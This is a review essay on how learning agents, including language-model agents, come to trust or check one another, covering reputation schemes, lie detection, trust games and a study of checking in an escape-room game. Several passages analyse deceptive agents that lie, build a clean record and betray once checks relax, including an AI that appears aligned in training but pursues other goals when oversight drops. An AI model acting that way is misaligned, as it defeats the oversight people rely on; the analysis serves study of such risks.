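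Groups of ten COOPER agents learned to cooperate in a game where a donor can accept a cost to give its partner a larger benefit. When the benefit was 0.5 and the cost 0.1, agents trained with a standard algorithm and no reputation ended up defecting. COOPER agents cooperated considerably less without the gossip network. Without the network for direct experience, they did not learn to cooperate at all, because gossip was no use to them without experience to check it against.

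The learned rule doesn't look much like trust, however. When every agent could hear every other, agents tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and to cooperate with partners they had defected against. The agents also passed on their opinions unaltered, so none could spread a false rumour. When agents learn a number from reward alone, they learn one that helps them earn reward, and it may not track reliability.

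### Learning which neighbours to ignore

Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022), in *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, gave each agent a separate yes-or-no trust setting for every neighbour. The agents sit on a square grid and have to agree on the value 1. Each starts with 0 with a probability of up to 30 per cent, and otherwise with 1. In every round, an agent receives its neighbours' values, then picks a value at random from its own and those of the neighbours it trusts. Unreliable agents always send 0.

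If an agent has four neighbours, one of them unreliable, and trusts them all, it runs a 20 per cent risk of picking up the false value in each round when the other three are right. Distrusting the unreliable neighbour removes the risk. The agents use Q-learning to learn which neighbours to trust. The state is the agent's current list of trust settings, and its action is to switch one setting or change nothing. All settings return to "trust" at the start of each 30-round episode, so the agent keeps only a learned tendency to switch certain neighbours to "distrust". This works only if the neighbours stay in the same positions, as they did for all 20,000 training episodes of a run.

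Fung and colleagues compared these agents with two fixed baselines, one that trusted everybody and an "oracle" that trusted exactly the reliable neighbours. The learning agents ended with the right value significantly more often than the agents that trusted everybody. This held on grids of up to 100 agents, and also when unreliable agents sent 0 or 1 at random.

Yet the agents judged their neighbours poorly. Their settings often differed from the oracle's, they trusted few neighbours, and two reliable agents seldom trusted each other. They often kept their own value, which is a good strategy in this task. If agents trusted nobody and kept their starting values, between 70 and 100 per cent of them would be right, depending on the noise. The study has no baseline of agents that trust nobody, so the gain may reflect general caution as much as an ability to tell reliable neighbours from unreliable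 ones.

The reward may be partly responsible. An agent gets +1 if it and all its neighbours hold the value 1, and −1 otherwise. An agent beside a neighbour that always holds 0 therefore gets −1 in every round, whether or not it trusts that neighbour, and can't learn anything from the reward. When a quarter of the 16 agents are unreliable, about three in four of the reliable agents in the middle of the grid have such a neighbour.

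### Comparing messages with conduct

An agent can also judge a sender by whether its actions fit what it says. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, built such a check for the map-covering task in which Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent had learned to send false messages. Agents now transmit what they observe in a readable form. The receiver asks what it would do itself if it saw what the sender claims to see, and compares this with the sender's next move:

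gap = value of the move the receiver would make − value of the sender's actual move

The receiver calculates both values with its own network. If the gap between them is above a threshold, the move counts as inconsistent with the message. For example, a sender that reports unexplored cells to the east and then walks west will probably fail the test.

Each agent starts by believing every other with probability 1 and adjusts this belief after each move. After an inconsistent move at step t, it subtracts

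3.7 × (inconsistent moves so far) / t

and after a consistent move it adds 3.7 times the corresponding share of consistent moves. A first inconsistency at step 2 thus costs 1.85, more than the whole belief, while one at step 20 costs only 0.185. A sender with 19 consistent moves behind it would regain that loss with its next consistent move, if the belief stays between 0 and 1. So the check deals harshly with agents that lie from the outset and very leniently with those that lie now and then.

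Piazza and Behzadan tested the check, which looks at whether agents' messages match their moves, with three cooperative agents and one selfish one. They compared it with no defence and with a message filter, a network that learns what cooperative messages normally look like and rejects the rest. At its best, the filter protected the team about as well as the check did. But when the cooperative agents trained further in the presence of the selfish one, their messages changed and the filter began to reject honest ones. The check did as well as before, because it doesn't depend on what messages look like.

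The trust mechanism distrusted cooperative agents more often than it trusted the selfish one. These false alarms may be acceptable in a team where a single liar does great damage. But between competitors that could gain from dealing with each other, each false alarm means a lost deal.

The check also demands a lot of the receiver, which must see the sender's moves, independently verify the sender's position, and know how a cooperative agent in that position would act. Piazza and Behzadan meet the last requirement by giving all cooperative agents the same policy, or by having them publish the networks that evaluate their moves. Competitors have different goals and would be unlikely to publish these networks.

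### Personal experience and hearsay

*Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Babashov and Gini, 2026), a workshop paper, compares several ways to estimate the probability that an opponent will cooperate. Personal trust uses only the agent's own experience. After each round, the estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 if the opponent cooperated and towards 0 if it defected. Hearsay uses only reports from other agents, called witnesses.

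A third estimate combines the two. It follows TRAVOS, a trust system that Teacy and colleagues published in 2006 for agents that form temporary organisations. The direct part is the beta score from earlier. The witness part is an average of the reports, weighted by how credible each witness is:

witness estimate = Σ (credibility × report) / Σ credibility

trust = (1 − β) × direct estimate + β × witness estimate

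The weight β is larger when the agent has little experience of its own. Suppose an opponent has cooperated with the agent twice and defected once, which gives a direct estimate of 3/5, or 0.6. One witness with a credibility of 0.9 puts the opponent's cooperation at 0.3, and another with a credibility of 0.1 puts it at 1. Weighted by credibility, their average is 0.27 + 0.1 = 0.37, whereas a plain average would be 0.65. With β at 0.5, the agent's trust is 0.485.

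The estimate then enters the agent's decision as a bonus on top of the values it has learned. Babashov and Gini had agents of each type play 25 rounds against each of 47 fixed strategies, with five repetitions. They also included an agent that guesses the opponent's type by Bayes' rule, and an "adversarial" one that gives false reports as a witness. An agent that cooperated with a willing partner throughout would earn 75 points:

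| Agent | Average points per match | Against probing opponents | Against deceptive opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAVOS-like | 63.3 | 50.4 | 56.6 |
| Hearsay only | 63.3 | 50.4 | 56.6 |
| Personal experience only | 61.4 | 33.2 | 55.3 |
| Bayesian types | 53.6 | 34.8 | 57.4 |
| Adversarial | 45.2 | 46.8 | 49.4 |

Nearly all of hearsay's advantage over personal experience comes from the probing opponents, which test an agent in the first few rounds and exploit it if it's too forgiving. This makes sense, because a warning from others is most useful in those early rounds. But the overall difference is 1.9 points, about 3 per cent, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.69). The only three significant differences were between a trusting agent and the adversarial one. The TRAVOS-like and hearsay agents scored the same against every group of opponents, so an agent's own experience apparently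 added nothing to the reports from others.

None of this shows that trust helped, since the study has no agent that learns without a trust estimate. Babashov and Gini acknowledge that they still need to compare their agents with one. They also note that no one can tell from points alone whether an agent cooperates well or exploits others well.

The payoffs are a further difficulty. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 and defecting against one earns −1, so an agent facing a defector does better to cooperate, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma it would do better to defect. If an opponent cooperates with probability t, cooperating in a single round earns 3t on average and defecting earns 5t − (1 − t), which is more when t is above one third. An agent that looked only one round ahead would therefore defect against opponents it trusted and cooperate with those it thought almost certain to defect.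 Trust may still favour cooperation over several rounds, but the results don't automatically apply to the other games studied in this field.

Agents can also use trust to decide whose advice to take. In Weinberg (2025), *Trust-Based Social Learning for Communication (TSLEC) Protocol Evolution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, four negotiating agents teach each other their successful strategies, and none tries to mislead the others. A learner adds 0.1 to its trust in a teacher that earned more than the learner's own recent average, and subtracts 0.05 otherwise. The agents' final average reward was 12.8, compared with 12.3 without teaching, and they got close to their final level in 52 episodes instead of 69.

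The rule would be risky with rivals. Under its numbers, trust builds faster than it erodes, although Weinberg says the opposite, and a teacher that meets the standard only 40 per cent of the time gains trust on average. The learner also judges the teacher by the rewards it earned, not by whether its advice worked, so a rival that earned high rewards by giving bad advice would look like an excellent teacher.

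### What the mechanisms take for granted

The mechanisms differ mainly in what an agent has to know about the others:

| Mechanism | Must the agent recognise others? | What must it observe? | Does it need mostly honest sources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETL | No | Its own reward and surroundings | No, but it can't single out offenders |
| Learned consensus trust | Yes, as fixed neighbours | A reward that reveals the right answer | No |
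| Theory-of-mind check | Yes, within an episode | Readable messages, moves and positions | No, but it needs a model of honest behaviour |
| Personal trust | Yes | The opponent's past moves | No |
| TRAVOS-like trust and hearsay | Yes, including the witnesses | Witness reports and, for TRAVOS, past moves | Yes, by credibility |
| COOPER | Yes | Partners' moves and neighbours' opinions | Not tested, as nobody lied |

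An honest majority matters when agents rely on reports. Suppose an opponent cooperates 20 per cent of the time, honest witnesses report 0.2, and liars report 0.8. If all witnesses are equally credible, the estimate is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the share of liars, so it passes 0.5 when more than half the witnesses lie. If the agent weights reports by credibility, a few credible liars can outweigh many honest witnesses with low credibility, so the agent also needs a sound way to judge its witnesses.

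Some defences require the designer to assume how many agents are lying. *BARD-MARL* (2026) describes a way to detect bad agents among traffic lights that share learned messages. The detector gives each agent a suspicion score, and in the experiments an assumed share of bad agents determined how many it flagged. If the designer assumes 20 per cent, the detector will flag a fifth of the agents even when all of them are honest.

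### Adversaries that did not learn

None of the adversaries in these tests trained against the mechanism it faced. ETL's opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the 47 strategies in the workshop tournament and the unreliable agents in the consensus task were all scripted. The selfish agent in the map-covering task learned to lie, but it trained against a team without the check.

A learning opponent could probably exploit most of these mechanisms. Suppose an ETL agent uses the weights above, with cooperation giving full support and defection a dissatisfaction of 1. An opponent that defects every third round moves the agent's trust from 1 to about 0.8, then to 0.9 and back to 1, so trust never gets near the threshold of 0.5. If the agent keeps cooperating, the opponent earns an average of 3.67 points a round and the agent earns 2, whereas both would earn 3 if they always cooperated. Different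 weights would change how often the opponent could defect, but it could adapt to them, like the trustee that learned the threshold for the beta score.

The theory-of-mind check is harder to fool because a liar's reports have to be consistent with its moves. A liar can still manage this, because there are far more possible observations than moves. For example, a selfish agent that wants to go east can report a false observation in which going east would be right. If training penalised each inconsistency, the agent might learn to choose its lies this way, much as Pittaras's agents apparently learned to evade the classifier. The check would still limit which lies the agent could tell, so it may be worth having.

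Basing trust on track records also gives an adversary something new to attack. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that the performance of one language model trained or prompted to use its peers' track records fell by more than 40 per cent when those records pointed to the wrong peer. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with suitable settings, adjustable trust weights between language-model agents remained effective against adaptive attackers. However, a central manager in that system sets the weights by testing every agent on questions with known answers.

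## What would justify trusting an agent that can mislead?

An adversary can exploit its track record because it chooses the behavior that goes into the record. A thermometer can be wrong, but it has nothing to gain from its errors, so its user only needs to know how often and how badly it errs. Philosophers have long debated whether relying on an object differs from trusting a person, and the answer affects what evidence an agent should ask for before trusting a rival.

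### Why the ability to mislead matters

Most philosophers regard trust as reliance with something added. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by how people respond to failure. A broken alarm clock disappoints its owner, whereas a friend can betray someone who trusted him. An earlier edition of the entry adds that a trustworthy person must have the power to betray. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who applied the distinction to machines in 1996: "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted".

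The difference between a faulty source and a deceptive one matters to a learning agent even if the agent doesn't feel betrayed. Suppose a receiver acts on ten reports, nine with 1 unit at stake and one with 20. If the reports come from a faulty sensor that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, whatever the stakes, the receiver loses 0.1 × (9 + 20) = 2.9 units on average. A rival that lies only about the large stake is also right nine times out of ten, but the receiver loses 20 units. The error rate is therefore all the receiver needs to know about the sensor, but to predict the rival it also needs to know when the rival gains from lying.

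Some philosophers think people can trust things that cannot mislead them. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, gives the example of a climber who trusts a rope because he no longer thinks about its reliability. A New Statesman (2021) essay on the same idea describes someone who felt betrayed by the ground. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, argues that a basic trust in objects, the environment and one's own senses comes before any justified belief. The definition of trust as reduced monitoring also covers the rope, since the climber has stopped checking it.

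These are good reasons to count relying on a rope as trust, but they don't show that the same evidence would justify trusting a rival. A climber can test a rope in advance because it holds as well in a test as it does on the cliff, whereas an agent that can mislead may behave well only during the test. So even someone who accepts Nguyen's view needs a different kind of evidence to justify trusting such an agent.

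Baier thought a trustor relies on the trustee's goodwill, which an agent trained only on its own payoff does not have. Russell Hardin's account suits such agents better. In a passage that InterPARES Trust reproduces, he says he trusts people who value continuing their relationship with him and so have their own reasons to consider his interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. On Hardin's account he would be trustworthy, provided the women never find out. A learning trustee presents the same problem, because it has a reason to protect the trustor's interests only where the trustor would notice a breach.

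### What a clean record can show

By Bayes' rule, a record raises the probability that a partner is honest only if an honest partner is more likely than a deceiver to produce it. Suppose a trustor believes that 70 per cent of possible partners are honest and never lie. It then observes ten rounds with one partner without finding a lie. What it should conclude depends on how the other 30 per cent behave:

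| How deceivers behave | Chance that a deceiver has ten clean rounds | Probability that the partner is honest |
|---|---|---|
| All lie in a fifth of rounds | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Half lie in a fifth of rounds, half wait | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| All wait for a better moment | 1 | 0.70 |

The calculation for the first row is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8¹⁰). If all deceivers wait, the trustor learns nothing from the record, because honest and dishonest partners have behaved identically. If half of them wait indefinitely, even an endless clean record can't raise the probability above about 0.82.

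A flawless record can even be evidence that a partner is dishonest. Suppose honest partners make an innocent mistake in 5 per cent of rounds, while patient deceivers take care to make none. Ten flawless rounds then lower the probability that the partner is honest from 0.70 to 0.58.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and whose reliability can be judged only by its actions. An agent becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. Even a hostile agent may do this for a while, because credibility gives it better opportunities later. The theory also describes when an agent benefits from exploiting its reputation.

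In the trust game, that moment may come when the trustor sends an unusually large transfer. Suppose a trustee with a discount factor of 0.9 usually receives 1 unit, which is tripled, and returns half of the tripled amount. If a betrayal ends the relationship, the trustee loses 1.5 in every later round, or 13.5 in total after discounting. Keeping everything from a transfer of k units gains it an extra 1.5k. The trustee will therefore honour ordinary transfers but betray the trustor once k exceeds 9.

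Sobel saw his theory as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts, because a deceiver has to be useful while it builds its reputation. In the trust game, ten honest rounds put the trustor 5 units ahead, and losing 1 unit to a betrayal would still leave it 4 ahead. If it sent 10 units in that round, it would end up 5 behind. So a trustor can profit from a partner without ever establishing that the partner is honest, as long as it doesn't risk more than it has already gained.

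### Trust with occasional checks

A trustor can also keep checking after it has begun to trust. Perret and colleagues tested this approach against an opponent designed to exploit it. Their agents play a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma for many rounds and lose ε from their payoff whenever they check what their partner did. Of the five strategies, always cooperating and always defecting involve no checking, while Tit-for-Tat checks every round.

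A trust-based cooperator, or truster, plays Tit-for-Tat until it has seen θ more cooperative moves than defections. From then on it cooperates, and it checks only with probability p. If it catches a defection, it returns to Tit-for-Tat permanently. The fifth strategy, the exploiter, cooperates until it reaches the same threshold and then always defects.

The exploiter's first defection always succeeds, and each later one succeeds only if no check has exposed it yet. In a game of r rounds, the expected number of successful defections is

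n = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = [1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ)] / p

Let mutual cooperation pay 1 and mutual defection 0. T is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, and S is what that cooperator gets. Perret and colleagues' formulas for the average payoff per round then simplify to

exploiter = [θ(1 − ε) + T · n] / r

exploited truster = [θ(1 − ε) + S · n − ε(r − θ − n)] / r

Two trusters who meet each earn 1 − ε[θ + p(r − θ)] / r. The table applies these formulas to the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, where T is 1.5 and S is −0.5, with 50 rounds, a threshold of 3 and a cost of 0.25 per check:

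| Checks after the threshold | Successful defections | Exploiter | Exploited truster | Each of two trusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 1 | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.75 |
| 25% of rounds | 4 | 0.17 | −0.21 | 0.93 |
| 4% of rounds | 21.3 | 0.68 | −0.30 | 0.98 |
| Never | 47 | 1.46 | −0.43 | 0.99 |

Trusters that check in a quarter of rounds keep most of the reward they would lose by checking every round, and exploiting them is still a poor choice. An exploiter earns 0.17 a round, when it could have earned 0.93 as a truster. With these payoffs, exploiting a truster earns more than mutual trust only if the truster checks in fewer than about 2 per cent of rounds. If trusters go from checking in 4 per cent of rounds to never checking, they gain only 0.01 a round from each other, but an exploiter's earnings more than double.

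Most of the exploited truster's losses come after it discovers the betrayal. If it checks 25 per cent of the time, it loses 2 units in total to the exploiter's four successful defections, then spends 10.75 units checking a partner that defects in every remaining round. A truster that stopped cooperating with a proven cheat would avoid this expense.

The exploiter is also rather crude, because it defects as soon as it can. If it knew when the game would end, it would do better to wait. Against a truster that checks 25 per cent of the time, its best plan is to defect only in the last two rounds, which gains it 0.625 units more than cooperating throughout. If the truster checks 4 per cent of the time, the exploiter should defect in the last ten rounds, which gains it about 2.6 units more.

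The checks also have to be unpredictable. If a truster checked every fourth round, an exploiter that knew the schedule could defect in the other three and earn (3 × 1.5 + 1) / 4 = 1.375 a round without the truster noticing.

### Which games favour trust

Perret and colleagues then let the strategies compete in a population of 100 agents. An agent compares its payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

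1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in payoff))

With β at 0.1, an agent has a 52.5 per cent chance of copying another that earns 1 unit more per round, so luck matters a great deal. Agents also occasionally try a new strategy at random. The researchers calculated what share of the time the population would spend with each strategy.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trusters were the most common strategy when checks had an intermediate cost. Tit-for-Tat became rarer as the cost rose, and at high costs most agents always defected. Exploiters are designed to abuse trust, but adding them and trusters to the other three strategies still increased cooperation at every cost tested.

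Trusters were also common in the Stag Hunt and in the Snowdrift game, where cooperating is the better reply even to a defector, but they did little to increase cooperation in either game. In the Stag Hunt, Tit-for-Tat helps cooperation get started, and agents that always cooperate can then take over because they never lose payoff by checking. This supports distinguishing trust from cooperation, since trust was widespread in a game where cooperation hardly depended on it.

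The results changed when agents sometimes made the wrong move by accident. Trusters became rarer as errors increased, but were still fairly common at an error rate of 5 per cent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they increased cooperation most when agents erred in about 2 to 3 per cent of rounds, and they now increased cooperation in the Stag Hunt too.

Trusters cope with errors because they overlook most of them. If a partner errs in 3 per cent of rounds, Tit-for-Tat retaliates against a mistake about once every 33 rounds, while a truster that checks a quarter of the time notices one only about once every 133. Cutting checks from 25 to 4 per cent of rounds increased cooperation in the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift games but reduced it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where deliberate defection is the greater danger.

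An earlier study of the Prisoner's Dilemma, *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020), found that careless trust can do harm. When checks reduced payoffs only slightly and trusters seldom made them, exploiters spread and agents cooperated less than they would have without either strategy. Exploiters also dominated when the stakes were very high and the game lasted only about 20 rounds. Han and colleagues attribute this to the huge gain from defecting against a cooperator, but that can't be the whole explanation, because higher stakes raise the reward for cooperation by the same factor. Higher stakes also make agents copy higher-scoring strategies almost without fail, so the result may partly reflect the model's imitation rule.

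Both models put trusters at a disadvantage by assuming that the exploiter knows exactly when its partner will stop checking every round. Han and colleagues call this the worst case and advise trusters not to reveal their threshold. Other assumptions favor trusters, because the exploiter can't vary its timing and neither side adapts its threshold or its rate of checking. Perret and colleagues also assume that a truster never forgives. Forgiveness might allow more cooperation over time, but it would give exploiters another opportunity once they had earned back the truster's confidence.

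### Learners that leave the checking to others

In those models, agents copy one another. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) also studies agents that learn from their own rewards. A user and an AI developer meet for ten rounds, and the developer's product is either safe or unsafe throughout. The developer earns 4 in each round that the user adopts the product, minus 0.5 if it is safe or a fine of 0.1 if it is unsafe. The user gains 4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one.

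Some users always adopt the product and others never do. Three other types check it and drop it if it is unsafe. Tit-for-Tat users check every round. Trusting users check only a quarter of the time after three good rounds, and distrusting users do the same after three bad ones. This lets distrusting users avoid the waste that ruined Perret and colleagues' exploited truster.

Bashir and colleagues had 100 users and 100 developers choose among these strategies by Q-learning, with random partners in each game. When checks were free, developers learned to make safe products, and users split evenly among the three types that check. At a cost of 1 per check, many users learned to adopt without checking, but enough trusting users remained to keep developers making safe products. At a cost of 1.5, more developers made unsafe products. At 2, Tit-for-Tat and trusting users died out, unsafe products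 took over, and users learned to refuse them.

A few vigilant users are enough to make safety the better choice for a developer. A safe developer earns 3.5 a round from every user who adopts. An unsafe one earns 3.9 a round from users who never check, but an average of only 0.39 from those who do, because they drop it after one round. Safety therefore earns more if just over 11 per cent of the users willing to adopt also check.

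But each user would rather leave the checking to someone else. With a safe developer and a cost of 1 per check, a user who never checks earns 4 a round, a trusting user about 3.5 and a Tit-for-Tat user 3. As developers become more reliable, more users learn to stop checking, which eventually makes unsafe products profitable again. This cycle repeated in a version of the model where successful strategies spread through a very large population and the cost per check was 0.5.

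More exploration made the developers more reliable. When agents chose at random in 10 per cent of games instead of 1 per cent, 56 per cent of developers still made safe products at a cost of 2 per check. In Zheng and colleagues' trust game, exploration weakened trust because it caused accidental betrayals. Here it also causes accidental checks, because three of the five user strategies involve checking. Random choices alone make about 6 per cent of users check, more than half the share needed to deter developers from making unsafe products. Faster learning made developers less reliable because users gave up checking sooner.

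No developer in this study gains a user's trust and then abuses it. If one could make a safe product for three rounds and an unsafe one afterwards, it would earn 3.78 a round from users who never check and 2.40 from trusting users. About 20 per cent of adopting users would have to be trusting ones for honesty to earn more, instead of 11 per cent. The study shows that learners can restrain unreliable partners, but it doesn't test whether they can resist an agent that builds trust before abusing it.

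### What the trustee can supply

A trustor often has to decide before there is anything to check. A trustee that wants its business can then change its own incentives, so that honesty pays even for a selfish agent. In the trust game with a transfer of 1, a multiplier of 3 and a promise to return half, it would take the following:

| What the trustee supplies | What makes honesty pay |
|---|---|
| A stake in the future | A discount factor of at least 0.5, if one betrayal ends all dealings |
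| A lasting identity | Without one, newcomers must wait at least two rounds for a transfer (at a discount factor of 0.9) |
| A binding commitment | A deposit of at least 1.5 that the trustee loses if it betrays |
| Openness to inspection | A simulation of the trustee before at least half of all encounters |

It is hard to assess how much future dealings matter to a learning agent. A trained agent with fixed weights does what its training rewarded, so the prospect of future dealings restrains it only if betrayal led to fewer of them during training. The trustor also can't see the trustee's discount factor, so an impatient trustee can look the same as a patient one until there is more to gain from betrayal.

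For a trustee to have a stake in the future, it must also be unable to discard its record. If strangers receive transfers at once, a trustee can betray its partner, take a new name and start again. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that operators can deploy software agents remotely and create or destroy them easily. It suggests unique identifiers, which would make reputation systems possible. Another option is to make every newcomer wait for transfers, but honest newcomers would then have to wait because others have cheated.

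An operator may retrain or replace an agent without changing its identifier, in which case the agent's record describes a policy that no longer exists. Hammond and colleagues note that operators might claim to run one kind of agent while running another. They mention cryptographic methods that could prove how an operator trained a model or that a particular model produced an output. Even if such proofs established that an agent was the same one as before, it could still behave differently.

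A trustee can commit itself so that it can't break a promise, or can break it only at a significant loss. A deposit is a simple example. A trustee that betrays gets 3 but loses its deposit, while one that returns half keeps 1.5, so a deposit above 1.5 makes betrayal unprofitable even in a single encounter. Software may be able to make commitments that people can't. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI system that commits to erasing private information after use, something people can't do at will with their own memories.

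A third party has to hold the deposit and decide whether the trustee kept its word, so the trustor has to trust that party. The deposit also covers only the conduct named in the agreement. A complete guarantee may be the best solution where available, but like the contract in the first section, it replaces trust instead of justifying it.

Commitments also make threats more credible. Ransomware becomes more effective if the attacker can guarantee that it will restore the victim's files after payment. Hammond and colleagues also warn about mistaken commitments. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear strike if its leaders were incapacitated. A false alarm in such a system could be disastrous because nobody could easily call off the strike. Other agents can also exploit a trustee that has committed to cooperating whatever they do.

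The last possibility is to let the trustor run a copy of the trustee's program and see whether it returns the money. Suppose the trustor does this before a share q of encounters, and the trustee can't distinguish a simulation from the real game. An honest trustee earns 1.5 each time. A dishonest one earns 3 when the trustor doesn't run the simulation and nothing when it does, or 3 × (1 − q) on average, so honesty earns at least as much once q reaches one half. According to Hammond and colleagues, theory shows that simulation can reduce the losses from mistrust, but researchers have not yet studied it with strategic agents in real use.

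This example depends mainly on the assumption that the trustee can't recognise a simulation. Perret and colleagues compare their exploiter to an AI system that appears to share its developers' goals during training but pursues others once they relax oversight. Inspecting such a system's behaviour shows only how it behaves while being inspected. Reading the program would avoid the problem in principle, but the weights of a neural network are hard to interpret.

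Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, points out that deception doesn't require lying, so a trustor that can verify every message may still miss it. For example, a seller could truthfully report every strength of a product but leave out its one serious fault, and each statement would pass the check. The trustor therefore has to inspect what the trustee knows as well as what it says, and a competitor has good reasons to keep its knowledge private.

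### What the trustor needs

These safeguards work only if the trustor knows what it is guarding against. Suppose a betrayal would bring the trustee an extra gain g, while discovery would cost it the rest of a relationship worth V. A trustor that checks with probability p makes a single betrayal unprofitable if

p ≥ g / V

If the trustee would gain 0.5 units by betraying the trustor and expects another 20 from the relationship, checking 2.5 per cent of the time is enough to deter betrayal. If a rival of the trustor secretly offers the trustee 10 units for one betrayal, the trustor has to check more than half the time. The offer doesn't appear in the trustor's records, so the trustor needs to know who else gains from its losses.

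A trustor that models the trustee's incentives can misjudge it if the model's assumptions are wrong. Alon and colleagues' sceptical receiver did worse against a simple sender because it expected a cleverer one. Incentives also predict a learner's behaviour poorly until it has learned from them. In Zheng and colleagues' trust game, patient trustees betrayed their partners early in training even though trustworthiness would have earned them more in the long run, so a trustor that had correctly calculated their interests would still have lost money.

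Trusting an agent that is still learning can make sense even before there is evidence that it is trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "therapeutic trust", as when parents leave the house to teenagers who may well abuse that trust, hoping to make them more responsible. A trustor can likewise accept some losses so that a learning trustee can discover that honesty brings further transfers. This will fail if the trustee gives too little weight to future rewards or has already learned how its conduct affects transfers.

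The trustor also needs a response to betrayal that it would carry out. Suppose the multiplier is 6, so a trustee that returns half gives back 3 for every unit sent. If the trustee betrays the trustor every second time, the trustor still gets back 1.5 on average, so it would lose money by withdrawing. A trustee that has learned this can ignore the threat of withdrawal and earn 4.5 a round instead of 3. If the trustor can switch to another trustee that always returns half, it loses nothing by leaving, and the threat becomes credible.

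The same difficulty affects the decision to keep checking. Once regular simulations have made a trustee honest, each further simulation lowers the trustor's payoff and reveals nothing new. But if the trustor stops, a trustee that notices can go back to cheating. The trustor therefore has to commit to continuing the simulations even when they keep showing that the trustee is honest.

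## Do language-model agents trust each other, and should they?

A trustor that keeps checking a reliable partner uses resources to learn what it already expects, so it has a reason to stop. In 2026, researchers measured when agents based on language models stop checking. Unlike the Q-learners of earlier sections, these agents come to a first encounter having learned to predict a huge amount of human writing, which is full of promises, betrayals and advice about whom to believe. Developers then train the models to follow instructions and behave acceptably, partly through RL. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2026) suggest that models can therefore simulate some aspects of trustworthiness, and note that they also reproduce human cognitive biases.

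In most experiments, the model's weights stay fixed, so the agent adapts only through the text it receives, such as the conversation so far or a summary of earlier games. It can come to rely on a partner within a few games, whereas Zheng and colleagues' Q-learners needed about a million rounds. But it loses that trust if someone deletes the text, and friendly words may affect its trust even when they contain no evidence that the partner is reliable.

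### A price on checking a teammate

Chen measured trust in an escape-room game for four agents. Each agent solves one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when one agent submits all four answers as a password. An agent can't see the others' puzzles or answers, only which agents support an answer to each puzzle. In each round it can pass, submit a password, or pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it itself. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it. If nobody submits a password, a randomly chosen agent dies. Each agent starts a game with four coins, and those that escape alive keep their remaining coins as their score.

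Three of the agents are copies of the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script that makes its answer wrong in certain games. Nobody tells the copies when D is wrong, so they have to work it out from a conflicting answer or a teammate's death. They carry a running summary from game to game, except in the baseline condition, where they start every game without a history. The table shows the average number of checks per game:

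| Model | No history | D always right | Fall | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 5.17 |

The four more capable models cut their checks by about 60 to 85 per cent when D was reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking hardly changed. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is unclear, because Chen calls the drop in its checks statistically significant in the main results but not in the appendix.

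These falls reflect how far the copies relied on each other as well as how far they trusted D. GPT-5.1 aimed 7 per cent of its checks at D when it had no history and 14 per cent when D was reliable. Its checks of D therefore fell from roughly 0.20 to 0.06 per game, but most of the overall fall was in checks of its own copies, which dropped from 2.6 to 0.36.

After D's single early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48 per cent of its checks at D, and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised D's share of its checks from 3 to 28 per cent. Opus and Sonnet did not single D out, and Sonnet made as many checks as if D had never failed. Trust was easier to disturb once it was established. When D was right for three games and then wrong in two, Opus made 2.51 checks per game instead of 1.33, and Sonnet made 2.87 instead of 2.20.

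Chen also compared runs in which D was wrong in the first two games with runs in which it was wrong in the first and fifth. Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at D after the clustered failures and 24 per cent after the spread ones, while Opus aimed 53 and 37 per cent. An agent that simply counted evidence would not show this pattern. With a forgetting factor of 0.8, the beta score from earlier would end slightly lower after the spread failures (0.79) than after the clustered ones (0.81), because the spread ones include a more recent failure. Chen suggests that the models compress D's record into a story, in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable".

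Clustering the failures changed whom the two Claude models checked, but barely changed how often they checked. Sonnet made 2.13 checks per game after clustered failures and 2.11 after spread-out ones, while Opus made 2.23 and 2.27. The evidence suggests that clustered failures made the models suspicious of D for longer, but not that they made the models more cautious overall.

### What indecision costs

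Heavy checking was a losing strategy in this game. In the table, the columns for checks, survival and deaths cover all conditions in which D failed at least once:

| Model | Checks per game | Agents that survive | Deaths because nobody submitted a password | Score, D always right | Score, D wrong in first two games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
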